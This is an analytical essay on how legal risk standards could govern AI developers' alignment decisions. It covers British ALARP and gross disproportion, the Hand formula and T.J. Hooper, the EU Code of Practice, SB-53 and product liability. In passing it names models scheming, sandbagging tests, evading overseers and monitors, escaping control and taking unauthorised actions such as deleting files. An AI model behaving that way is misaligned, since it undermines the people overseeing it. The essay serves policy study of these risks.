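Inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, usually start with established good practice rather than arithmetic. Under *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for its own staff, they first compare a company's precautions with the controls that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in that kind of case. A company may do something different if it can show that its method works at least as well. Where the technology is new and has no established good practice, the company does what it can from existing practice and then works from first principles, looking for further measures that would reduce the risk and applying Asquith's test to each.

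Most such decisions need only judgment. HSE gives two deliberately easy examples. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

Regulators also sort risks into three bands, a scheme first developed for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE published them in 1988 and revised them four years later (HSE, 1992). *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to other industries in 2001. A risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, is normally intolerable. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for either group. People may tolerate a risk between those levels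 for the sake of the benefits if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. For comparison, the average British worker's risk of a fatal accident at work is below 1 in 100,000 a year.

The ALARP duty applies whatever the size of the risk, according to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the October 2025 guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE. Many diagrams of these bands wrongly show the duty applying only in the middle one. In ONR's guide, the bands mostly determine how much attention the regulator gives. An operator can therefore break the law by leaving a cheap improvement out of a very safe plant, and doing everything reasonably practicable can still leave a plant intolerably dangerous.

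The bands also work badly for the kind of accident that worries AI developers, because they measure the risk to one person. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million of the world's eight billion people, with everyone equally at risk. Each person's risk is about 1 in 80 million a year, far inside the broadly acceptable band, though the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Under HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis, companies must take account of the extent and severity of major accidents as well as the risk to each person.

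### How much weight safety gets

When a company does value both costs and benefits in money, it needs to know how far the cost may exceed the benefit before the disproportion becomes gross. The courts have never given a figure, and HSE has no formula, only rules of thumb from the Sizewell B inquiry, which held its hearings from 1983 to 1985 (HSE's guidance dates the inquiry to 1987). John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested there that costs might reach three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested a factor of about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is high. HSE's nuclear inspectors took Locke's figures as their starting point, and the inspectors of other hazardous installations used similar ones.

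With a disproportion factor, the rule becomes simple to state. A company may refuse a measure only if

cost of the measure > disproportion factor × reduction in the probability of harm × value of the harm

The best-known rule without a weighting comes from an American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew moved some mooring lines in New York Harbor, and a barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for the attendant's absence. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who doesn't take those precautions is negligent if B is less than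 P multiplied by L. Because wartime traffic crowded the harbour and the January days were short, Hand thought it fair to expect an attendant aboard during working hours.

Hand's formula is the British rule with a disproportion factor of one. If a precaution costs $2 million and prevents $1 million of expected harm, a company following Hand may skip it. Under a factor of three, the company must take the precaution because it has to spend up to $3 million to prevent that harm. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit GPG* (2019), a guide for British pipeline operators, cites Irish regulators who treat the ALARP duty as higher than the ordinary common-law duty of care.

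One good reason for the extra weight is that the company keeps the money it saves by leaving out a measure, while part of the danger falls on people who get none of that money. Another is that the company usually makes the estimates and has a motive to make the danger look small and the measure expensive. A factor of three or ten gives some protection against moderate errors of that kind, but it doesn't help much if the company has understated the probability of harm a hundredfold.

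Some British lawyers and officials think the weighting is a mistake. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, and that HSE applies it to a criminal statute passed a quarter of a century later. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court case about hearing loss in knitting factories, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on words that require an employer only to do what is reasonably practicable. A government taskforce on nuclear regulation took up his point in 2025. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* reports that the taskforce recommended that ministers use secondary legislation to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk.

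The government supported all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). It also promised an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability of risk, according to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). Anyone who proposes the British test for AI is therefore proposing a rule that Britain may soon relax. But the reformers are complaining about nuclear power, where engineers have decades of operating records and excessive caution can keep dirtier power stations running. AI developers have no comparable records, so the case for a margin in favour of safety is stronger for them.

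### An illustrative six-week delay

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue has a model ready for release. Its alignment team asks for six more weeks to find and train away a tendency to evade its overseers. Six weeks of revenue is about $5.8 billion (50 × 6/52). The team believes the work would lower the chance of an accident that kills a million people by 1 in 10,000, averting 100 expected deaths. If each death is valued at $10 million, the delay averts $1 billion of expected harm.

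| Disproportion factor | Most the company must be ready to spend | A delay costing $5.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain balancing, as in Hand's formula) | $1 billion | May refuse |
| 2 (low risk to the public) | $2 billion | May refuse |
| 3 (risk to workers) | $3 billion | May refuse |
| 10 (high risk to the public) | $10 billion | Must delay |

The delay fails plain balancing by a wide margin, but a factor of ten would require it. The decision changes at a factor of 5.8, so it depends on whether this is a "high" or a "low" risk to the public. The danger to any one person is minute, so the company could argue for a factor of two, but the accident would be worse than anything Locke had to consider. HSE holds that a company should consider both individual risk and the size of the accident, and that the acceptable disproportion rises with the risk. That supports a factor of ten, but not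 conclusively, because these factors are a rule of thumb for power stations.

HSE also expects a company to vary its assumptions and check whether the answer changes, especially when it uses the figures to reject a measure. With a factor of ten, the delay is no longer compulsory if the work lowers the chance of the accident by less than about 1 in 17,000. No alignment team can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 17,000, and every attempt to cost a catastrophe has the same difficulty.

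The $5.8 billion is easier to check and almost certainly too high, because a company that delays a new model continues to sell its old ones. If the new model would raise revenue from $50 billion to $60 billion a year, a six-week delay would cost about $1.2 billion in sales. The lost profit would be smaller, since the company would save the computing power needed to serve the extra customers. At $1.2 billion, plain balancing still narrowly rejects the delay, but a factor of two is enough to require it. ONR allows nuclear operators to count lost profit but warns them against inflating it. For example, if a plant has to shut for maintenance anyway, its operator may count only the extra days that a new safety measure adds. Similarly, an AI company could run the extra alignment work alongside security testing that already has to happen, in which case the delay might cost very little.

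### Which alignment measures count

A company can be at fault only for failing to take a measure it could have taken. Under the Australian definition, this includes measures it ought reasonably to have known about. A developer could not plead ignorance of a published training method that had worked on similar models. It would have a much better excuse for not using a method that had only been proposed or had worked only on far smaller models. Spending more hours on a known method and withholding a feature also count as measures.

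ONR expects companies to consider partial measures where the full one would cost too much. A developer with a good reason not to delay its whole release for six weeks might still have to limit the model to a few hundred vetted customers during that time, or release it without the ability to run code. ONR is also sceptical of arguments based only on how briefly people will be exposed to a danger. The same scepticism would apply to a developer that wanted to release a flawed model on a Monday because it expected a fix by Friday.

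A developer can meet the standard without using the best measures anyone has. ONR defines "good" practice as good enough, and treats the highest standard of control as more than the law requires. HSE warns its inspectors not to assume that a precaution is reasonably practicable because a few employers have adopted it. If one AI laboratory spends four months auditing each model, that alone doesn't oblige the others to do the same. But it does show that such audits are possible, and a competitor that refuses to do them would need a reason based on what they cost and what they find.

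The order in which a company considers measures can change which ones it must take. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the same accident, the expected harm is $1 billion. New alignment training would halve the chance and cost $1 billion. On its own, the training averts $500 million of expected harm, so with a factor of ten the company must spend up to $5 billion on it and has to go ahead. If the company first installs a monitor that stops nine in ten such accidents, only $100 million of expected harm is left. The training then averts only $50 million, and the company may refuse it because it costs more than ten times that amount.

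Refusing is sensible if the monitor is that good. But a model that tries to evade its overseers may also evade the monitor, and then the company has used an optimistic estimate to justify skipping work that would have removed the problem. British practice partly addresses this. ONR prefers companies to eliminate a hazard, then to reduce it, and only then to control it, and it expects them to start their comparison with the safest option instead of the cheapest. For a developer, this means first asking whether the model needs the dangerous ability at all, then considering training before monitoring.

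Timing raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer could remove material on building weapons from its training data for $5 million before training starts. Once the model is trained, the same measure would mean retraining it, perhaps for $1 billion. A developer that considers safety only at the end can truthfully report that the measure is grossly disproportionate, even though its own delay made it so. The ALARP duty is continuous, and ONR expects nuclear operators to compare options throughout the design of a plant, when changes are still cheap. An AI version would have to work the same way, with developers recording a decision before the expensive training run begins.

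### Which costs count

ONR lets a company count any cost that the company itself bears in taking a measure, including profit lost while a plant is shut. By that rule, lost market position counts to the extent that it means lost profit. If a month's delay would cause a developer to lose a large customer for three years, the developer may count three years' profit from that customer. It would need evidence of the loss, because "we might fall behind" can otherwise justify refusing almost any measure. The argument that a less careful rival would take the lead is separate, because it is about danger to the public and depends on what the rival would do.

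Under ONR's approach, delayed benefits to customers count only through the sales the company loses, because the company does not bear the customers' own losses. Similarly, a nuclear operator cannot refuse a safety measure because of the expense to the operator of a neighbouring site. ONR also does not consider the national need for electricity or for lower carbon emissions, which it believes it has no legal authority to judge.

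This is the weakest part of the analogy. It seems arbitrary to count the developer's lost profit but not the health of patients who have to wait longer for a treatment. A legislature that wrote an ALARP rule for AI could include such benefits, but it would then have to include similar harms. A developer that counted the patients who gain from an early release would also have to count the workers who lose their jobs sooner, and the estimate would soon be about the merits of AI in general instead of six more weeks of testing. A rule that excludes these wider effects leaves out something important, but a regulator can use it.

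A company's ability to pay does not change how much it must do to reduce risk. ONR holds all operators to the same standard, whatever their size or resources, and *Edwards* weighs the risk against the sacrifice without considering how much money the owner has. If poverty were an excuse, the companies with the least money could impose the most danger, and workers' legal protection would depend on their employer's finances. A small AI developer that cannot afford to test a dangerous model properly may not go ahead without the tests, just as a mine owner who cannot afford props may not keep mining without them.

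If lost profit counts as a cost, however, the rule oddly lets a company refuse a delay simply because it makes more money from the dangerous product. A second developer with the same model and the same risk but only $500 million in annual revenue would forgo about $58 million over six weeks, so even plain balancing would require it to delay. The $50 billion company can refuse at a factor of two or three. A larger company will usually have more users and so create more risk, which partly offsets this difference, but not for a risk such as theft of the model's weights, where one stolen copy is enough to cause the harm.

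### ALARP in safety cases for AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three researchers at the University of York, made the fullest attempt to connect this tradition with AI alignment in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They examined the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched since 2024 and found that these borrowed the name from older industries but left out much of the method. In a typical sketch, the developer argues, once a model is finished, that it is safe to deploy because tests have not revealed a dangerous ability or tendency. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. They want developers to identify hazards at the start, eliminate those they can, reduce the others, and record why they accepted the remaining risk.

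Feakins and colleagues use ALARP to solve a problem with extinction risk. Human extinction would seem to be infinitely severe, so if a model had even a negligible chance of causing it, no finite amount of safety work could make the risk acceptable. Under ALARP, a developer might still deploy the model once the effort needed to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

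ALARP (reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable") gives a usable answer only if someone first puts a finite value on the catastrophe. If the harm is infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate for a measure that lowers its probability at all, and the developer could stop only when it ran out of measures that made a difference. The principle is still useful because it shifts the question from whether the total risk is acceptable to whether a particular next step is worth taking, which people can often agree on even when they disagree about the total risk.

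The paper is also less demanding of developers than the case law. In one of its examples, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception, reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept the rest as residual risk. They say the "risk owner" decides whether to accept a risk or spend more on reducing it. In British law the company makes that decision initially, but a court can overrule it. A fall from 10% to 1% is good evidence of progress but does not in itself discharge the duty. The developer would have to look for a measure that would lower the rate to 0.1%, and then either adopt it or explain why the cost was grossly disproportionate.

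### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic applies its own cost-benefit test to its whole enterprise, whereas ALARP requires a company to justify leaving out the next safeguard. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports that assess the overall danger from its models and explain whether it thinks the "corresponding benefits to the world" justify training and deploying them. The February report had a section on the benefits of operating as a frontier AI company, followed by a "risk-benefit determination".

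The August 2026 report covered each main danger separately before reaching that judgment. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes. The AI commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research "low", with less confidence than before, and the risk from biological weapons low but not negligible. Anthropic also accepted that its work speeds up other developers, who copy its models' outputs, use Claude in their own research, pick up its methods and attract investment by pointing to its success.

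Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt to develop a novel biological weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that a successful weapon would be used. Its high-end estimate for the overall risk was about 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, and other estimates it cited were as low as 1 in 20,000. Zvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, and objects that even a 2% chance per decade would be very serious.

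Anthropic weighed the risks against the benefits it sees in being at the frontier, which include delaying and restricting access to its Mythos Preview model, refusing some military and surveillance uses, supporting safety legislation, researching alignment, and publishing information about its own failures. The argument is largely that a successful company with good practices improves the whole industry. Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test for society as a whole, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also reported. Zvi gives these benefits some credit but notes that Anthropic cannot be objective about them. Most are also impossible to quantify. Nobody knows how much the world gains from one company supporting a bill, for example, so a reader cannot tell how much additional risk would have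 reversed the result.

A company can pass this test while failing the British one. The same report disclosed that, for almost a year, Anthropic had run about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 contractors without its biological-weapons classifiers, because the traffic carried a label meant for internal use. Correcting a label takes little effort. Under ALARP, the only issue would be whether Anthropic could reasonably have found and corrected it sooner, and its support for legislation would be irrelevant. An error like this counts for little in a judgment about the whole company, because the benefits of everything else Anthropic does can outweigh it.

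Conversely, a developer might take every reasonably practicable measure and still have a model whose dangers exceed its benefits, because nobody has yet invented a good enough safeguard. ALARP would not stop that release. In the nuclear industry, if ONR judges the risk from an ageing plant to be intolerable, it expects the operator to shut the plant down, unless there is no safer alternative, even if no further improvement would be reasonably practicable.

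## Matching the state of the art

A state-of-the-art standard requires an alignment team to run a better test than the one it ran if someone has published one. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe or put a monetary value on one. A team may be unable to tell a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster from a 1 in 17,000 chance but still know that a better test exists.

Outsiders can check whether a company has matched the state of the art more easily than they can check a risk estimate, because there is a record of whether it ran a particular audit. The standard also rises as research advances. Anthropic gave up its lists of required safeguards partly because they went out of date, but a rule that refers to the best current methods without naming them avoids that problem. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect hidden goals, its rivals have to adopt it or find something as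 good. Courts and engineers have used rules like this for decades, in disputes about tugboats, factory chimneys and infected blood.

### Three benchmarks that people confuse

Suppose eight companies sell AI agents. Six of them run each new agent through 500 scripted tasks to look for misbehaviour. Two of those six also have another model spend two weeks searching for situations in which the agent deceives its user, and all eight companies accept that this search is the best method any of them has. A university group has published a way to detect deception from a model's internal activity. This method caught cases that the two-week search missed, and two other groups reproduced the result, but no company uses it yet.

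The scripted tasks are common practice, the search is best practice, and the university's method is the state of the art. These labels follow the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which defines "best practice" as what the developers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk at a given time. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice".

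Anthropic has promised to match its competitors in some situations. If the competitors are careless, such a promise may amount to common practice or less. British inspectors start from recognised good practice, which is not necessarily the best practice.

### The European Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

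The Code sets its highest standard for assessing how dangerous a model is. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods to test a model, work out how it might cause harm, and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. Their tests must minimise the chance that a model hides its abilities by deliberately doing badly. Testers must have enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Independent outside testers must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already judged acceptable or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified.

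Safeguards must be "appropriate", which includes withstanding people who try to break them. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it comes from best practice, the state of the art or something newer. According to the preamble, this will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Simple methods could therefore be enough for a company that sells a small model for summarising text, but probably not for the developer of an autonomous agent.

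Alignment training is one of these safeguards, so a developer may be held to a stricter standard for its alignment tests than for its training. If a first-rate audit finds that an agent deletes files outside its assignment, the developer can fix the problem with an ordinary training method, but it must then use state-of-the-art techniques to check that the fix works. This seems right, since it is better to use an old method that has been shown to work than a new one that might.

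Even a company that uses the best methods must determine that the risk is acceptable before it releases a model. It must first define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what the model can do, and explain how it will use them to make that decision. It must also add a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves later or someone gets around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If it goes ahead, it must give the EU's AI Office its reasons and describe the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

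The Code requires evidence that meets a state-of-the-art standard and makes release depend on an acceptability test. But the company writes that test itself, and the Code sets no numerical limit on risk.

The standard can also change after release. A company must update its report to the AI Office if better testing methods materially undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. At a meeting with signatories on July 17, 2026, the AI Office presented ways to use data on how people use a model as evidence about its risks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The experts who led the drafting had asked for more in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which called for regular reviews of the text, perhaps every two years, and continuing guidance on how to comply as the field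 changes.

### California's weaker wording

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

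A company could meet the first requirement with a framework that adopts few of those practices, because it only has to describe its approach. The word "consensus" lowers the benchmark further. In the example of the eight companies, the fortnight's search would qualify because everyone accepts it as the best method, but if three companies disputed its value, there might be no consensus to incorporate. The university's method would not qualify. When companies publish reports on new models, the law encourages but does not require them to match or exceed industry best practice in what they disclose.

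These references may still matter in court. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what was reasonable and treat common practice as evidence, but not proof, of that. If most large developers' frameworks promise a certain audit, someone injured by a model whose developer skipped that audit could cite the frameworks to show it was feasible.

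### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges up the American coast towards New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow sank. The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast forecasts of strengthening winds, and four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, but the two masters missed the forecasts because their radios were broken. The radios belonged to the masters, as the tugs' owner had not supplied any. Only one company on the coast routinely supplied its tugs with radios.

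In *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the negligence formula in *Carroll Towing*, held the tugs liable for going without working radios. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must have the final say. Hand found no custom either way, since some tugs had sets and some did not, so his principle is broader than the facts required. The case is nonetheless famous for overruling an industry's custom, and Kierans and colleagues describe going without a radio as common practice at the time.

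The Supreme Court of Washington State applied the principle to a real custom in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but the court held the doctors in the case negligent anyway. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a page that lists later cases citing Hand's opinion, records the ruling.

These cases imply that a developer could be negligent for omitting an alignment test that most of its rivals also omit, but not that it must use every method at the research frontier. Hand emphasised that a radio cost little, worked reliably and gave great protection, and the masters would probably have taken shelter if they had heard the evening forecast. A cheap automated audit that reliably finds deception would be comparable to the radio if the developer would have acted on the result, but an experimental technique that takes a year to adapt to each model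 would not. The ruling therefore supports a benchmark well above common practice but somewhat below the state of the art as the EU Code defines it.

### Best available techniques in pollution law

Under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive, regulators base factories' permits on the "best available techniques". "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" if it has been developed on a scale that lets the industry use it under economically and technically viable conditions. This rules out a filter that has worked only in a laboratory, but a technique can qualify even if no factory in the country uses it yet.

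Under an AI version of the European rules for factories, a developer would not have to use a method that had worked only on models a thousandth the size of its own, but it could not reject a method because it came from a foreign rival. The European timetable would be far too slow for AI, though. Factories normally have up to four years to comply after the European Commission adopts new conclusions about the best techniques for their industry, and an AI company may release several generations of models in that time.

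For toxic air pollutants, the US Clean Air Act requires existing factories in an industry to keep emissions at least as low as the average of the cleanest 12%, or of the cleanest five if the industry has fewer than 30 factories. A new factory must match the best-controlled similar one. Factories can generally choose their own methods as long as their emissions are low enough.

Suppose five leading AI developers ran the same test and found that their agents took unauthorised actions in 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and 3.5% of tasks. The rule for existing factories would set the limit at the average, 1%. Four of the five would already comply, because in such a small industry the "best five" would include every developer. The rule for new factories would require each new model to match the best result, 0.1%. The second rule makes more sense for AI, because a developer can change a model before release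 far more cheaply than a factory owner can rebuild an old plant.

Both rules depend on a common measurement. An inspector can measure the mercury leaving two chimneys with the same instrument, but AI developers mostly design their own tests, and a model can score well because its test was easy.

### Defects that nobody could have found

European manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they took care. But since 1985, most EU countries have allowed a "development risk" defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The European Court of Justice explained in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997) that this knowledge means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry usually did.

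A new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It keeps the defence, but knowledge that emerges while the product is still under the manufacturer's control now counts too. AI developers usually run their models on their own servers and can change them at any time. A test published six months after a release could therefore remove the defence for harm the model causes later.

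Courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers dangers that are known in general but undetectable in a particular product, so how much the defence would protect the developer of a misaligned model is uncertain. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before anyone could screen blood for the virus. The English judge rejected the defence because doctors already knew that some blood was infected. Two years earlier, a Dutch court had accepted the defence for blood that carried HIV.

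AI researchers already know that a model may behave well in tests and badly in use. Under the English approach, a developer could not escape liability by showing that no test would have revealed the problem in its model. Under the Dutch approach, that defence might succeed, which would give developers a strong reason to run the best tests available. Under either approach, the law only determines who pays after someone is hurt and does not stop the release.

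### What the developers report doing

Leading developers have published enough about their alignment work to allow a rough comparison. The entries for OpenAI come mostly from its 2026 publications. The others come from 2025 documents, including Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, Google DeepMind's reports on its Gemini 2.5 models and xAI's risk management framework.

| Developer | Alignment tests | Monitoring and related safeguards |
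|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fixed sets of tests, adversarial audits, and simulated tasks with tempting targets | Detectors on a model's internal activity, automated investigators, and staff on call |
| Anthropic | Simulated situations that probe for deception, hidden goals, self-preservation and sabotage, with some study of the model's internal workings | Classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content |
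| Google DeepMind | Tests of whether a model could evade oversight and understand its own situation | Automated monitoring, proposed for models able to get around basic oversight |
| xAI | A public test of whether a model lies under pressure | Filters on requests about biological and chemical weapons |

Three of the four developers test for deception or an ability to evade oversight in specially designed situations. DeepMind's tests measure what a model could do if it tried, while Anthropic and OpenAI also look at what it tends to do. Classifiers for weapons requests guard against misuse but provide little evidence about alignment.

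The developers agree even less about what counts as a passing result. OpenAI's Astra did not go after the tempting targets in any of its simulated runs, but no published rule required that. xAI did set a threshold in August 2025, requiring a lying rate below 50% on MASK, which tests whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure.

OpenAI and Anthropic partly overcame the lack of common tests in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. OpenAI focused on jailbreaks, false statements, scheming and whether a model prioritizes the right instructions. The exercise showed that rivals can test each other's models, but the two companies largely measured different things.

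Broader surveys also find more agreement about kinds of measure than about how well they must work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared company documents with a draft of the Code and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the Code's measures. But the work behind such passages may vary widely. Testing for deception, for example, could mean a month of expert work or an afternoon with a questionnaire. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared eight developers with the final Code. Its companion document, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), found no published safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

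A regulator could use this evidence to compile a reasonable list of methods that a leading developer ought to use, beginning with adversarial audits and monitoring of what agents do. To set a required level of performance, it would also need several developers to run the same tests under the same conditions and publish the results.

### Cheaper alignment research

If AI makes alignment research cheaper, the standard developers are expected to match may rise quickly. Where researchers can measure a failure, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), AI agents could in principle try many ways of training it out of a small model and keep whichever scores best.

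Suppose, with invented figures, that a team of five needs three months and $500,000 to fix one such failure, and that agents could do it with $20,000 of computing power. Fixing ten failures would cost $200,000 instead of $5 million. A small developer would then find it much harder to argue that it couldn't afford the work. Developers might have to search for a fix for every failure they can measure, rather than only apply published ones as before.

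A fix that works on a small model may fail on the largest ones, so copying it would not be enough to meet the standard, but a developer would have good reason to try it and check the results. Agents doing automated research would also need a failure they can score. If their work makes measurable failures easy to fix, the standard could rise rapidly for sycophancy and hardly at all for models hiding their intentions, which may be the more dangerous problem.

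### When the best method is not good enough

An AI developer could match the state of the art and still release a dangerous model, just as a surgeon in 1840 could use the best methods of the day and still lose many patients to infection. If a model has ten dangerous tendencies and the best audit in the world finds seven, a developer that runs the audit and fixes all seven will release a model with the other three.

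A developer could realistically match the state of the art and still not have done enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice "remains limited". The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, considers safety benchmarks, including those for loss of control, to be still in development. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes its evaluations as state-of-the-art but calls its risk levels for loss of control "exploratory", except for those concerning AI self-improvement. At the highest exploratory level, a model is so stealthy that monitoring its actions and written reasoning cannot reliably detect whether it is escaping human control, so a company could have the best monitor of that kind and still be unable to rely on it.

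Defenders of the standard can reply that it was never meant to work alone. The EU Code requires an acceptable level of risk as well as advanced methods. Similarly, American law on toxic air pollutants requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard based on the cleanest factories, then within eight years to examine the remaining danger and tighten the standard if public health requires it. Defenders might add that a developer can always withhold a model, so one that releases a model with inadequate safeguards has not done everything it could.

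Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that matching the state of the art isn't always enough. To know when a developer should withhold a model despite using the best methods, someone has to judge how much remaining risk is too much, and comparing the developer's methods with others can't settle that. The state of the art works better as a minimum standard for how thoroughly a developer looks for misalignment. A developer that falls short of it is in a poor position to claim that the remaining risk is small.

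### Who decides what counts as state of the art

Companies have a reason to keep the benchmark low. A developer that invents an excellent but expensive audit may have to run it on every future model, so it might prefer not to invent it, or not to publish the results. If the benchmark depends on what developers accept, they can also keep it low by disagreeing. xAI's passing mark for honesty suggests how low a company may set its own standard.

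The incentive is sometimes the reverse, since a company that has already built a good monitor benefits if its rivals have to build one too. But *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more dependable approach, in which academics, civil society and independent experts help decide which methods qualify, along with the companies. The paper points out that neither the AI Act nor the Code explains how to decide this. Under this proposal, a university group could raise the benchmark for everyone if others reproduced its results, even if no developer had adopted its method.

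Under the proposal, a method must pass three tests. It must be technically feasible for developers to use, it must strike a good balance between effectiveness and burden, and outsiders must be able to check the claims made for it. The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the proposal, summarises it in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026). The summary recommends that the AI Office keep a register of methods that pass, with restricted access to sensitive details. The EU's Scientific Panel, a body of up to 60 independent experts, would advise on disputed cases. Its members were appointed on June 1, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

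In the survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 98% thought them technically feasible. This agreement is a good reason to include such audits in the benchmark, though the survey measured expert opinion, not how many dangerous models the audits would catch.

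The second test brings back some of the difficulty the standard was supposed to avoid. To decide whether a six-week audit strikes a good balance between effectiveness and burden, someone has to weigh the delay against the danger, much as under the British rule. This is easier when two methods find the same problems and one costs half as much, but hard when the more expensive method finds one extra problem that might be catastrophic. The Future Society demands more when risks are high or uncertain, even at greater cost, but does not say how much more.

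Outsiders also need access to the models to show that a better method exists. Under the Code, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning the models produce. Models that are no more dangerous than ones already judged acceptable are exempt. Signatories publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish unwelcome findings.

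## A fixed limit on the risk that remains

A developer can match the state of the art, take every reasonably practicable measure, and still have a model with a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Supporters of a risk limit would not let it release that model, because people face the same danger whether or not anyone could have reduced it further. They would allow a release only after the developer shows that the residual risk is below a stated limit. Otherwise, the developer has to wait for better safeguards or release something less dangerous. British regulators apply a similar rule only to risks they judge intolerable, but supporters of a risk limit would apply it to every release.

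In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made an early case for applying such limits to AI. They argue mainly that a limit on risk concerns harm directly, while computing power and ability are only proxies for it. A company that relies on these proxies may spend months guarding a harmless model or overlook a dangerous one.

A limit also lets a company compare different dangers in the same units. Suppose its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a mass-casualty cyberattack and a 1 in 100,000 chance of enabling an equally deadly biological attack. Spending the whole safety budget on making the biological risk ten times smaller would remove less than a fiftieth as much danger as halving the cyber risk. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would show this, but a limit obliges the company to act on them.

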